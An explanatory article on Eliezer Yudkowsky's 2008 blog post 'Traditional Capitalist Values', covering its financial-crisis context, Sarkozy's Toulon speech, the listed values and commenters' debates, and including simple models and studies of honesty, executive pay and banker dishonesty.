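# "Traditional Capitalist Values": Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post on the morality of honest trade

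## What is the post, and what prompted it?

"Traditional Capitalist Values" is a short essay that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 17 October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. It lists 26 values that admirers of capitalism see in it, such as honest dealing and doing what you signed up to do. Yudkowsky presents the list as part of a broader argument that people should find out how those who hold a moral outlook see themselves before attacking it. He did not fully share the capitalist outlook and called himself an "apostate" from it.

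### The blog and the series

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, California, which *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) lists as his affiliation. He also wrote about errors of judgment on Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human error and rationality. The economist Robin Hanson founded the blog, according to *Rationality: Abridged*, a reader's condensation of Yudkowsky's essays, and Yudkowsky wrote there daily for about two years. In 2009 he moved to the forum LessWrong, which now hosts his old posts. Readers call his essays from roughly 2006 to 2009 the Sequences, because many of them form connected series in which each post builds on earlier ones.

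Yudkowsky was posting about once a day at the time. The archive at GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists thirty of his posts between 3 and 31 October 2008, excluding two meetup notices. In the second half of September he wrote about the history of his own intellectual mistakes, and by mid-October he had turned to ethics. "Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies", posted on 15 October, argues that a lie needs further lies to protect it because facts are connected. "Traditional Capitalist Values" came next, early on 17 October by the archive's timestamps. Late the same day he posted "Dark Side Epistemology", on how people who defend a falsehood end up defending bad rules of reasoning as well.

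"Traditional Capitalist Values", a post about traders who keep their word, fits comfortably between the two posts about lying on either side of it, but it has never had a settled place in the series. The Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, an index of the essays by theme, lists eight posts from 14 to 21 October under the heading "Ethical Injunctions" and leaves this one out. The 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, which has 333 essays by LessWrong's count, also omits it, though the book's contents list includes both neighbouring posts and both of the older essays on which the post builds. Between the two neighbours, the book has a different essay, "Of Lies and Black Swan Blowups". The post therefore belongs only to the wider online Sequences, perhaps because it was tied to one month's news.

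LessWrong's readers later reposted the old essays in order for fresh discussion. In the rerun of "Traditional Capitalist Values", they summarized the post in one sentence as advice to try to understand a system's values as its practitioners believe them before discussing the system.

### The two posts it builds on

Yudkowsky opened the post by naming two essays he had written the year before. The post states their conclusions but skips most of the reasoning, so its context is hard to understand without them.

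*Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, dated 26 June 2007 in its rerun thread, starts from a finding in social psychology called the correspondence bias. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, define it as a tendency to infer a person's lasting traits from behaviour that the situation could explain entirely. For example, you might think a driver who cuts in front of you is reckless, when he may be on his way to a hospital.

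Yudkowsky first argues that the bias grows stronger when the act offends us. A monstrous deed seems to require a monstrous nature, or as he puts it, "We hypothesize mutants." But monstrous natures are rare, so an explanation that needs one is less likely to begin with. He suggests asking what the person might believe about his situation that would make the act less bizarre. If there is a credible answer, an ordinary nature is enough to explain the act. Finally, he argues that hardly anyone sees himself as the villain of his own life story, so an account of your enemy's motives that would make him look bad in his own eyes is almost certainly wrong.

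His example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, when nineteen men hijacked four airliners. Yudkowsky thought it far more likely that the hijackers saw themselves as heroes dying for what was right than that they were born with a disposition to hate freedom. With a different upbringing, he thought, they might have become police officers. He argued that some people resist this idea because they treat arguments as soldiers in a political fight, so anyone who denies that the enemy is a monster seems to be helping the enemy. Others fear that understanding the hijackers will lead to forgiving them, but Yudkowsky denied that it must. The hijackers' beliefs could still be false and their act unjustified, and his account did not imply that the passengers of United Flight 93 should have stood aside. He considered it a tragedy that you may have to shoot a man who is the hero of his own story, but he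 thought lying down to die would also be a tragedy.

The step about probability is the strong one. The third is overstated, because people often tell flattering stories about plain self-interest, so how a person sees himself may not be what motivates him. The hijackers' willingness to die for their story is good evidence that they believed it, but a banker who describes his bonus as a reward for merit has given no comparable evidence.

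The other essay, *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* (Yudkowsky, 2007), was published on 3 March and came out of an exchange with Hanson. Yudkowsky recalls that Hanson had proposed shops where people could buy products that are otherwise banned. Yudkowsky answered that some poor, honest mother of five, without much education, would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. Some people took this as an argument for regulation, but he had meant it simply as a prediction that supporters of the shops ought to accept as readily as opponents.

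*Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* separates questions of fact from questions of policy. Life on Earth either arose by natural selection or did not, so the evidence should accumulate on one side, because strong evidence is the kind you expect to find on only one side of such a question. A policy, however, is an action with many consequences, and there is no reason for them to be all good or all bad. An honest account of a good policy will usually include some harm.

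People rarely weigh a policy's costs against its benefits, partly because they treat arguments as soldiers and so try to refute any claim that their own policy has a cost. They also find it hard to bear that the universe is unfair. Some change their view of the facts, for instance by supposing that regulators will always choose in the customer's interest, so that regulation seems to have no cost. Others change their morality. A libertarian may decide that anyone who walks past the warning signs and poisons herself deserved it, so that the shops seem to have no cost either. Yudkowsky thought this second move only looked tough-minded, and that real toughness would be to say that the woman did not deserve to die, that her death would be horrible, and that the shops should stay open anyway because someone had weighed the costs against the benefits. He also thought it a mistake to split the difference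 between two popular positions, since a policy's benefits can far outweigh its costs, or the reverse.

Together the essays prepare readers for the exercise in the October 2008 post. The earlier essay allows you to grant that a system has real merits and still oppose it, which leaves less need to pretend that its admirers are wicked.

### Autumn 2008

By then the financial crisis was more than a year old. The St. Louis Fed's *Some Perspectives on the Notorious Summer of 2008* (2014) dates its start, as is usual, to August 2007, and says the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the insurer American International Group (AIG) set off the later panic. On Sunday 14 September 2008, Ben Bernanke and Timothy Geithner of the Federal Reserve and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson let Lehman fail after what VPM (2009) describes as a desperate search for a buyer. The firm, which was older than the Civil War,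 filed the largest bankruptcy in American history the next day. On 3 October President George W. Bush signed a $700 billion bailout, according to Workforce's *Lawmakers Vent About Exec Pay at Lehman Hearing* (2008). The accompanying recession would eliminate more than 8 million American jobs, and 4 million people would lose their homes to foreclosure, as St. Louis Public Radio later reported.

Public anger focused on executive pay. On 6 October, a committee of the House of Representatives questioned Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, for two hours. The chairman, the Democrat Henry Waxman, presented a chart that put Fuld's earnings between 2000 and 2007 at $484.8 million in salary, bonuses and stock options. According to Workforce, he asked, "Is this fair?" A Republican, John Mica, told Fuld, "If you haven't discovered your role, you're the villain today," according to ABC News' *Lehman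 Brothers Boss Defends $484 Million in Salary, Bonus* (2008), where Fuld is also called the "poster boy for Wall Street greed".

Waxman also explained in his statement, published in the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Committee Holds Hearing on Causes and Effects of the Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy*, that Lehman had invested with borrowed money. From 2004 to 2007 the borrowing magnified the firm's gains, and Lehman paid out more than $16 billion in bonuses. When mortgage investments lost value, the same borrowing depleted the firm's capital, but the bonuses had already been paid. The Washington Times (2008) reported that documents at the hearing showed more than $20 million going to top executives four days before the bankruptcy.

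Not everyone in the room blamed greed. Republicans on the committee complained that the Democrats were looking only at a Wall Street firm and refusing to examine Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies that had also needed rescue. The parties already disagreed over whether the market had failed or government had distorted it, and that dispute carried over to the quotation Yudkowsky put at the head of his post.

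### The Sarkozy speech

In the quotation, Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, says that the crisis was not a crisis of capitalism but of a system that had left capitalism's basic values behind and "betrayed the spirit of capitalism". Yudkowsky gave no source. Sarkozy said this in a speech in Toulon on 25 September 2008. Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that he wanted a "regulated capitalism" and punishment for those responsible, as DW's *UN Speech* (2008) reported.

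In his Toulon speech, *Discours de M. le Président de la République*, Sarkozy (2008) called it mad to think that markets are always right. He said that firms had hidden their risks, pay schemes had pushed traders to take ever larger risks, and banks had speculated when their job was to turn savings into loans. People responsible for disasters could leave with large payouts. Sarkozy said that this system was not capitalism. He described capitalism as an ethic and a morality that favored the long term over the short and the entrepreneur over the speculator, rewarded effort, and held people personally responsible for results. The sentence that Yudkowsky quotes comes right after this passage, and up to that point the two men's views are similar.

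Yudkowsky and Sarkozy disagree about the remedy. Yudkowsky's list casts government as the referee, who should not kick the ball. Sarkozy rejected anticapitalism, but he also declared laissez-faire finished. He gave French business until the end of the year to agree on limits to executive pay, and said he would legislate if it didn't. He said executives who had put their firms in difficulty should get no golden parachute, and that if managers had stock options, the other employees should have them too, or at least a share in profits. He also said the state should intervene where markets fail, even by buying stakes in companies, provided it knew when to withdraw. Crumley wrote in *Europe's Conservatives Sour On the Free Market*, published in *Time* magazine, that the conservative Sarkozy had "sounded like an indignant leftist".

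A commenter on the post, signing as A.B., made much the same point. A.B. wrote that Sarkozy was probably thinking of high pay for chief executives and of firms that behaved irresponsibly, and certainly not of capitalists mixing with the state, which Sarkozy encouraged. The speech supports this. Sarkozy's list of what went wrong doesn't include government favours to business, and his prime minister, François Fillon, citing the Toulon speech before the Assemblée nationale in October, blamed a capitalism with too little regulation or bad regulation. Still, Sarkozy's line was easy to misread. When he later repeated it in *The Washington Post*, a writer at National Review agreed with it and took the culprit to be "political capitalism", a market that politics had corrupted. Yudkowsky never says which reading he had in mind. The line works as an epigraph on either reading, because it only has to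 separate capitalism's values from the conduct of some capitalists.

Yudkowsky may have found Sarkozy's sentence in an American newspaper. On 13 October, four days before the post, *The Wall Street Journal* ran an opinion piece by Judy Shelton, "A Capitalist Manifesto", which CJR's *What She Said* (2008) recommended the same day. Her piece, now on the Independent Institute's site, quotes the sentence in exactly the English that Yudkowsky uses. Both versions omit a hedge in the French, where Sarkozy said that the system had "en quelque sorte" (in a way) betrayed capitalism's spirit. Shelton also compares government regulation to a referee. None of this proves that Yudkowsky drew on her piece, since he could have found the translation elsewhere and the referee comparison is common.

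### The remark

Yudkowsky wrote the post in response to a view he had heard more than once during the crisis, in conversation or online. It held that the heads of financial firms who took huge bonuses in the good years and ran when their "black-swan bets" blew up were only living by the usual values of capitalism: "grab all the money you can get". Such a bet pays a little most of the time and very rarely loses a great deal. A chief executive whose bonus depends on each year's profit does well out of it until the luck ends, and then most of the loss falls on other people. AIG had made such bets. In a statement included in *Oversight Committee Holds Hearing on the Causes and Effects of the AIG* (2008), from Speaker Pelosi's office, Waxman traced AIG's troubles to complex derivatives, chiefly contracts under which it collected regular fees and owed very large sums if borrowers defaulted. Sarkozy,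 unlike the people Yudkowsky kept hearing, had called this sort of conduct a betrayal of capitalism.

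## What does the post argue, and which values does it list?

Yudkowsky thought that "grab all the money you can get" misdescribed what capitalism's admirers believe. He argued that people phrase their real values to give themselves "warm fuzzies", his name for the good feeling they get from their own moral ideals. A real value system will therefore sound noble, at least to those who hold it. Nobody gets that feeling from a creed of grabbing, which sounds like something a critic made up as mockery.

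This reasoning is sound for ideals but proves nothing about conduct, since a man can believe in fair dealing and still grab all he can. Yudkowsky was happy for people to debate whether anyone lives up to the values, whether anyone should, and whether the results are as good as promised, but he wanted them to find out first how the other side sees itself. That order is practical because the list gives people a standard for judging capitalists. If capitalism meant grabbing, an executive who keeps his bonuses and leaves the losses to others would be a model capitalist, and nobody could accuse him of betraying anything.

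"Warm fuzzies" is a soft name for the feeling. A commenter, Zubon, observed that believers in martial honour would never use the phrase, though they too feel a warm glow from knowing what is good. After a reader who had worked in finance objected, Yudkowsky limited the claim to people who think of themselves as having a morality. This is a substantial concession, because some of the executives in the original remark may not think of themselves that way.

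Yudkowsky attributed the list to people who regard capitalism as noble, and named three of them: Paul Graham, a programmer who sold his company to Yahoo and later co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator; P. T. Barnum, the nineteenth-century showman; and Warren Buffett, the investor who then ran Berkshire Hathaway. The 26 values are in no strict order, and related ones are often far apart.

### Honesty and reputation

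Only two of the 26 values are directly about honesty, honest dealing (value 4) and doing what you signed up to do (value 7). Value 4 also ties honesty to reputation, so a trader has a selfish reason to be honest as well as a moral one.

Barnum gave the same reason. *The Role of Business Virtue in Economic Development*, by the political scientist John Mueller, quotes his warning that a dishonest man is soon found out and then finds "nearly every avenue to success" closed to him. Barnum thought honesty was the best policy even "as a mere matter of selfishness". Yudkowsky noted that Barnum never said "There's a sucker born every minute", and Mueller agrees. Mueller adds that Barnum ran his businesses honestly with a few exceptions, mostly early in his career. When Buffett took charge of the scandal-hit bank Salomon Brothers in 1991, he warned its staff that he would be understanding if they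 lost the firm money but ruthless if they lost it any reputation.

An argument for honesty based on reputation depends on how likely other people are to discover dishonesty, so it doesn't settle whether honesty is always in one's interest. Value 7 is limited in a different way, because a bank that pays a departing executive the bonus in his contract is doing what it agreed to do. Anyone who wants to condemn the 2008 bonuses using the list needs some of the other values.

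### Creating wealth

Values 1, 16, 17, 18 and 22 concern voluntary trade and the creation of value. Value 1 is to earn your money by supplying goods or services that other people want. Yudkowsky calls this "a great and noble and worthwhile endeavor" and says anyone who looks down on it is shallow.

Graham (2004), in *How to Make Wealth*, gives nearly the same rule as advice for getting rich by creating wealth: "You just have to do something people want." He defines wealth as goods themselves, such as food, houses and gadgets, and money as only a way of moving wealth around. Like value 16, he rejects the belief that the amount of wealth is fixed and one person's gain must therefore be another's loss, which he calls the Pie Fallacy. His example is a man who spends his summer restoring a beat-up old car. The world then has one more good car and nobody is poorer, apart from slight damage to the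 environment, which Graham concedes in a note.

The black-swan bets look bad by this standard. Graham lists speculation, fraud, monopoly and lobbying among the ways to get money without creating wealth. He also argues that anyone in a position to make a fortune, such as a chief executive or fund manager, must face "a terrifying possibility of loss". An executive who collects a bonus every good year and leaves the eventual loss to shareholders or taxpayers doesn't face that risk. Graham was too confident that chief executives face it, but his principle counts against the bankers.

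Value 17 is about making money, and it is easiest to understand by contrast with older ways of getting rich. Graham (2004) writes in *Mind the Gap* that for most of history people built fortunes by stealing. Herders raided cattle, William the Conqueror gave the estates of defeated Anglo-Saxon nobles to his followers, and Henry VIII did the same with the monasteries. In seventeenth-century England, government office was still a recognised route to wealth. Creating wealth replaced corruption as the best way to get rich only with the Industrial Revolution, and Graham thinks suspicion of the rich is left over from the earlier period.

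Ayn Rand gave a similar history in her novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957). In a speech on money, her character Francisco d'Anconia credits Americans with inventing the phrase "to make money" and says earlier peoples thought of wealth as a fixed quantity to seize, inherit or beg for. Graham agrees that wealth is not fixed but is less fond of the phrase. He warns that talk of making money can obscure how people make it, because it draws attention to the money and away from what customers want.

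They differ more over morality. For Rand, trade was part of an ethics in which selfishness is a virtue. Zubon thought that she used "selfishness" as a technical term for enlightened self-interest, and that her followers meant much the same as Yudkowsky's list but expressed it angrily. Graham mostly argues that getting rich by pleasing customers is possible and useful. *How to Earn a Billion Dollars* (Graham, 2026) responds to an American politician who had said that nobody could earn a billion dollars. Graham calculates that a startup whose revenue grows by 15 per cent a month will be making about 4,384 times as much after five years, and concludes that its founder can become a billionaire without cheating. The arithmetic is right, but it can't show how any particular company grew. *Graham Contra AOC* (CAV, 2026), a blog post by an admirer of Rand, praises the essay but complains that Graham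 does not see wealth creation as morally good. On that reading, the word "noble" in value 1 of Yudkowsky's list is closer to Rand than to Graham.

### Dividing the gain

Value 18 is about how much of the gain from a trade a seller should keep. Yudkowsky writes that you should create value in order to capture some of it, but shouldn't "feel obligated to capture all the value you create". He adds that if you have the stronger position, you should drive "a good bargain for yourself, but not a hateful one".

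Suppose a good costs the seller 40 to make and is worth 100 to the buyer. The seller gains the price minus 40, and the buyer gains 100 minus the price.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 95 | 55 | 5 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 |

The trade creates a total gain of 60, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller divide it. At a price of 100, the seller gets all of it and the buyer gains nothing. This is Yudkowsky's first reason for leaving the other side some of the gain, since otherwise other people "have no motive to participate". At 95 this reason no longer applies, because the buyer still comes out 5 ahead and should accept if the two will never meet again. Value 18 does not specify the point at which a good bargain becomes a hateful one.

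Yudkowsky's other reason is that someday you will be on the other side of the table. This reason is weaker than it looks, because restraint makes the gains more even but raises the total only if harsh terms would have caused some deals to fail. Suppose two firms make two such trades, and each is in the stronger position once. Each firm gains 60 in all, whether the stronger one always takes 55 and leaves 5 or always takes 40 and leaves 20. If one in four deals on the harsher terms failed, each firm would expect to gain 45 from those terms instead of 60.

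One commenter denied that value 18 was a capitalist value. He thought the real one was to strike the best deal you can, and he saw no reason to assume that the parties would deal again. Others replied that nearly all business is a repeated game, in which people deal again with each other or with others who have heard about them. Barnum would have agreed with them, since he said that men who drive sharp bargains as if they never expected to see the customer again "will not be mistaken". The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly has gone further than Yudkowsky, at least in the title of a Stanford talk, *Create More Value Than You Capture*. A seller who followed that rule strictly would charge less than 100 in the example but could still charge 95, because the trade would create 60 of value and the seller would capture 55.

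### Competition, thrift and jobs

Value 2 is competition without violence. A firm may take a rival's customers by serving them better, but not by force. Values 3, 5 and 14 concern thrift and long-term planning, including spending less than you earn and saving for a rainy day.

The list is closest to Barnum on thrift. In *The Art of Money Getting*, Barnum wrote that the road to wealth "consists simply in expending less than we earn", and he thought that more people failed at this than at almost anything else. Some, he said, think they are saving because they economise on candles or notepaper, but then spend far more on ribbons or parties. He tells of a man whose wife wanted a new sofa. The couple then bought chairs to match the sofa, tables to match the chairs, and finally a bigger house to suit the furniture, which brought the total cost to thirty thousand dollars. Barnum's remedy was to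 write down every expense under "necessaries" or "luxuries" and compare the columns. He also included a chapter titled "Avoid Debt".

Under values 8, 12 and 13, which are harsher, people should get ahead on merit and nobody has a right to a job. Graham gives the economic reasoning in *How to Make Wealth*. A company that pays its employees more than their work brings in will go out of business, so a job is only a way of doing something people want, with your work averaged together with everyone else's. This averaging makes individual merit hard to reward, because nobody can work out how much of a gadget's sales each engineer, designer or marketer earned. Large companies mostly pay a predictable salary instead. Graham's answer was to join a small group, where contributions are easier to measure. Value 19, admiration for people who create wealth together in a company, fits a little awkwardly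 with strict reward for individual merit.

### Taxes and government

Values 20, 21 and 23 deal with the state as referee and tax collector. Yudkowsky writes that citizens of lawful and just countries have the privilege and responsibility of paying "their low taxes", but that a good billionaire would not ask to pay a lower rate than his secretary.

The case for low taxes resembles one Graham makes in *Mind the Gap*. If a noise stops whenever you turn a fan off and starts again whenever you turn it on, you conclude that the fan is making it. He thinks wealth creation has started and stopped in the same way, depending on whether people could keep what they made. He counts wealth creation as on in northern Italy in 1100 and off in central France, which was still feudal. It was on in the United States in 1974 and off in England, where the top tax on investment income was 98 per cent. West and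 East Germany serve as his twin study. These are extreme cases he picked himself, and East Germany differed from West Germany in much more than tax. They are decent evidence against confiscation, but they don't show that a moderate tax does similar harm.

The reference to the secretary comes from Buffett, who complained in 2007 that he paid a smaller share of his income in tax than the people in his office did. This is probably the least traditional value on the list. Many defenders of capitalism would see no duty to refuse a lower rate, and Barnum and Graham don't suggest one in their advice on getting rich. Yudkowsky seems to have taken it from the conduct of one admired capitalist. It is also a modest demand, since the billionaire only has to avoid asking for special treatment and doesn't have to ask to pay more.

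### Wealth and giving

Values 15 and 24 to 26 are about having wealth and giving it away. Barnum's view of charity is close to value 25. He called charity a duty and a pleasure, but added that the public will buy from a generous man and avoid a miser, and he spoke of his own "profitable philanthropy". As with honesty, he offered a selfish reason for people who weren't moved by the moral one.

Value 24, which is more controversial, warns that unearned gains can do harm and recommends starting a business as a better way to help people in poor countries. In *[SEQ RERUN] Traditional Capitalist Values*, the 2012 discussion thread, a reader complained that this applies suspicion to charity but not to business. He or she argued that a foreign shop with lower prices can also bankrupt local producers, and that the people who lose their livelihoods may not be the ones who benefit from cheaper goods.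 Another reader answered that capitalists prefer the business because they think there is abundant evidence that competition benefits a community. But he admitted that the warning about unearned gains had much less support, since it is hard to argue that a free loaf of bread leaves a starving man worse off. He still opposed most large-scale aid, arguing that corrupt rulers steal it.

A third participant suggested forms of aid that someone with these values could accept. Donors could bring food to one place and pay local people the market wage to distribute it, or train local doctors who would then compete for patients. This seems right to me if the main worry is that aid is unearned, but it would do little for someone too ill to work and too poor to pay a doctor.

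### Where Yudkowsky parts company

After the list, Yudkowsky compares this morality to a city where he grew up, which he remembers fondly but no longer lives in. He has four reservations about it. He regards finance more as a useful tool than as "an ultimate end of intelligence", and doubts that it is the most fun people could have under ideal conditions. He has more sympathy than the list does for people who lose their jobs, because retraining is not always easy. He does not think the universe is set up to reward hard work. He also thinks money can corrupt people.

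The last of these separates him clearly from Rand. In the speech on money, d'Anconia denies that money corrupts an heir who is ruined by his fortune, and suggests that the heir corrupted the money. Graham shares Yudkowsky's reservation about hard work, as the commenter taelor pointed out. He writes in *Mind the Gap* that a customer should not pay extra because someone painted his house with a toothbrush. Effort matters to Graham only for what it produces, and even then the reward depends partly on luck. He reckons that a startup founder might be thirty times as productive as an ordinary employee and still get nothing, since most startups fail.

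The remark about finance drew the sharpest criticism. A commenter named PK, who had read Graham extensively, thought it was a straw man because it implied that capitalism's admirers regard finance as an ultimate end. Another reader defended the post's main point to PK but agreed that Yudkowsky probably wasn't following his own advice there. A third asked whether many people see capitalism as an end rather than just a very good means.

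A reply in the comments, evidently Yudkowsky's own, proposes a test of whether someone regards capitalism as a virtue in itself or as a tool suited to present conditions. If money faded away and people went back to barter, someone who saw capitalism as a virtue would be sad even if living standards had risen, while someone who saw it as a tool need not be. The reply's writer says he would be sad if nobody ever needed the virtues of rationality again, however well people lived, so he places himself in the "Bayesian Conspiracy" and not the "Capitalist Conspiracy".

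The distinction is real, but it does not answer PK, because it does not show that the people Yudkowsky named treat money as more than a tool. Graham plainly treats it as one. A person can also believe that trade is noble, as value 1 requires, without believing that it is the purpose of life.

Julian Morrison, another commenter, thought the list had missed a value. He wrote that free trade is the only known way for people to make each other better off without any goodwill between them, so it can connect people whose values differ wildly. He said that even humans could trade with "pebble-sorters", creatures in one of Yudkowsky's stories who care only about the number of pebbles in a heap. He added that this works only if neither side can use superior force, because a side strong enough to take what it wants has no need to buy it. Morrison's "only known way" is too strong, since a truce can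 also benefit two enemies who wish each other nothing but harm. But trade does more than stop them from hurting each other, because it gives each a reason to want the other to keep producing.

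## Do people in business live by these values?

Yudkowsky described what capitalism's admirers believe but not how they behave, which his commenters debated. One of them thought that people who write about an ideology are an unusual minority of those who follow it. On this view, Graham and Buffett could sincerely believe that capitalism benefits everyone, while the traders who do the daily work don't care whether it is productive. Another commenter asked whether a true capitalist would abandon these values in markets where they reduced his profits. If honesty is usually profitable, that conflict seldom arises, and even people who care only about money have a reason to follow these values.

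### The case that honesty pays

Mueller builds this case on Barnum in six propositions. Capitalism tends to reward honest, fair, civil and compassionate behaviour, but the reward is not obvious to those who would gain from it. Governments and churches find it hard to impose. Such behaviour develops best as a business innovation, which rivals copy once they see it working. Where it spreads, the economy grows, and Mueller thinks it was a substantial cause of the West's prosperity over the last two centuries.

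Yudkowsky claims only that virtue tends to lead to success in business. He concedes that some scoundrels get rich, just as some heavy smokers escape cancer. People miss the tendency partly because virtue often costs money today and repays it later, and partly because virtue goes against human nature. For example, an usher at Barnum's museum once wanted to whip a visitor who had said the usher was no gentleman. Barnum talked him out of it by explaining that the visitor would never come back and would take his friends elsewhere.

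Mueller's best example is the circus. Before Barnum, ticket takers regularly short-changed customers, pickpockets worked the grounds on commission, and thieves burgled houses while the owners watched the parade. This made quick profits until customers learned to stay away, and the whole trade was nearly ruined. Barnum used honest ticket takers and hired detectives to deal with the pickpockets, and people returned year after year. By 1910 circuses like his dominated the industry. The retailer John Wanamaker also profited from honest dealing. Haggling had been normal in shops and nobody took goods back, but he set fixed prices and offered refunds. He grew rich, and competitors imitated him.

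These stories support the claim that honesty can spread by imitation. The claim about the West's prosperity is much harder to establish. Mueller cites the historian Richard Tilly's finding that Prussian banks' business grew by 563 per cent over forty years while their bad debts fell by 20 per cent. More honest borrowers would explain that, but so would better courts or more careful lending. The economist Alfred Marshall, writing in 1890, thought that modern trade had encouraged habits of trust. Mueller thinks the trust came first, but his examples can't show which of them was right.

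### When cheating pays

The commenter who said that capitalists really value the best deal they can get was describing a world in which the parties meet only once. Richard Kennaway replied that almost all business is repeated, but he allowed exceptions such as airport taxis that overcharge arriving tourists. A simple repeated game shows how the taxi driver's situation differs from a shopkeeper's.

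Suppose honest trade earns a seller 3 in every round. If he cheats, he earns 5 in that round and 1 in each later round, because customers no longer trust him. Let *d* be how much the next round counts for him compared with this one. It will be low if he is impatient or may not be there for another round. Honest trade is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Honesty does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

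| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The calculation assumes that customers always catch a cheat. If they instead catch him with probability *q* in each round, and he earns 5 a round until they do, honesty pays only if *d* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). The next round must then count for at least two-thirds as much as this one if customers catch him half the time, and about 91 per cent as much if they catch him one time in ten. Barnum's argument depends heavily on his claim that a dishonest man is soon found out. That claim is more plausible for a circus, where a visitor can count his change, than for a complicated mortgage security, whose buyer may not learn for years what he bought.

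Even where honesty is profitable, a person who keeps his word only for the money doesn't value honesty itself. Anomaly (2017), in *Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress*, defines trustworthiness as a disposition to keep commitments without considering the advantage of breaking them. He argues that markets encourage this disposition because it is hard to fake when people deal with each other repeatedly and news of cheats travels. Some impostors still prosper, but he blames this mostly on poor laws and unequal information rather than on market exchange. The argument is plausible for a shopkeeper whose customers see him every week, but it is less reassuring about finance, where one side often knows far more than the other.

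### A bet that is good for the manager

The repeated game also works only if whoever cheats suffers for it later. A firm may have decades of business ahead of it, but a manager who cheats can leave before the consequences arrive.

Suppose a bet gains a bank $10 million in 95 years out of 100 and loses $300 million in the other five. On average, the bank loses $5.5 million a year (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300). A manager who receives a tenth of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss can expect to earn $950,000 a year. He has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a loss, in which case he leaves with $10 million and an excellent reputation. If he makes the bet every year until it fails or ten years have passed, he can expect about $7.6 million in bonuses, while the bank can expect to lose about $44 million before paying him.

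Owning part of the bank would give him a reason to refuse. If he owned a fraction *s* of it, he would expect to make 0.95 − 5.5*s* million dollars a year from the bet, so he would need to own more than 17 per cent of the bank to expect a loss. But a chief executive's bonus may be a far smaller share of a large bank's gains. If the bonus were 0.2 per cent of gains, owning about 0.35 per cent of the bank would be enough to deter him, provided he still held the shares when the loss came.

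### Bank pay before 2008

Some commentators argued after the crash that pay could not have encouraged reckless bets, because the heads of failed banks had lost fortunes in their own shares. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, tested this claim for Lehman and for Bear Stearns, an investment bank that JPMorgan bought in a fire sale in March 2008. They used securities filings to add up what the top five executives at each firm received from bonuses and shares between 2000 and 2008. The figures are in millions of 2009 dollars.

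| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of shares left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Each firm's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price. But the executives had been selling shares every year, and neither firm took back any bonuses when the profits behind them disappeared. Long-term shareholders lost most of their money. Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but add that this does not prove the incentive affected anyone's decisions. The executives still held many shares at the end, so they evidently did not expect the collapse.

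Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 98 banks and other lenders and found that a bank tended to do worse in the crisis when its chief executive's wealth had depended more strongly on the share price at the end of 2006. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower. If bad incentives had caused the losses, these banks should have done better, because their chief executives had more to lose alongside shareholders. Larger cash bonuses did not predict worse results. The median chief executive owned 0.4 per cent of his bank, and more than three-quarters of chief executives reported no share sales during the crisis. The average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million.

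The two studies' findings conflict less than Bhagat and Bolton (2011) suggest by treating them as rival explanations. Fahlenbrach and Stulz counted losses from the end of 2006, when share prices were high, whereas Bebchuk and colleagues started in 2000, so an executive could lose heavily after 2006 and still come out of the decade well ahead. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's larger study is good evidence against the idea that bank chiefs generally saw disaster coming and got out. It is weaker evidence that their incentives were sound, because shareholders in a heavily indebted bank can gain from risks whose worst losses fall on creditors or taxpayers. A chief executive who made this kind of black-swan bet with other people's money could still be serving his shareholders faithfully.

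### Honesty among bankers

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested whether bankers are honest when nobody is watching, which pay records can't show. Their study, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), involved 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked a random half about their jobs, to remind them of their professional identity, and the rest about things like how much television they watched. Each person then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but people collected their earnings only if the total they reported was at least as high as that of a randomly chosen participant from an earlier trial.

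The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they knew that honest reports should average about 50 per cent wins. Bankers who had answered questions about topics such as television reported 51.6 per cent, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2 per cent, which implies that they reported about 16 per cent of their losing tosses as wins. The researchers estimated that 26 per cent of this group cheated. Answering questions about their jobs had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries.

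They concluded that the prevailing culture of banking favours dishonesty. That was a lot to infer from one main experiment at one bank, and the University of Zurich was more cautious in its own summary. It reported similar results from 80 employees of other banks, but warned against concluding that bankers in general are dishonest or that the whole industry has a bad culture.

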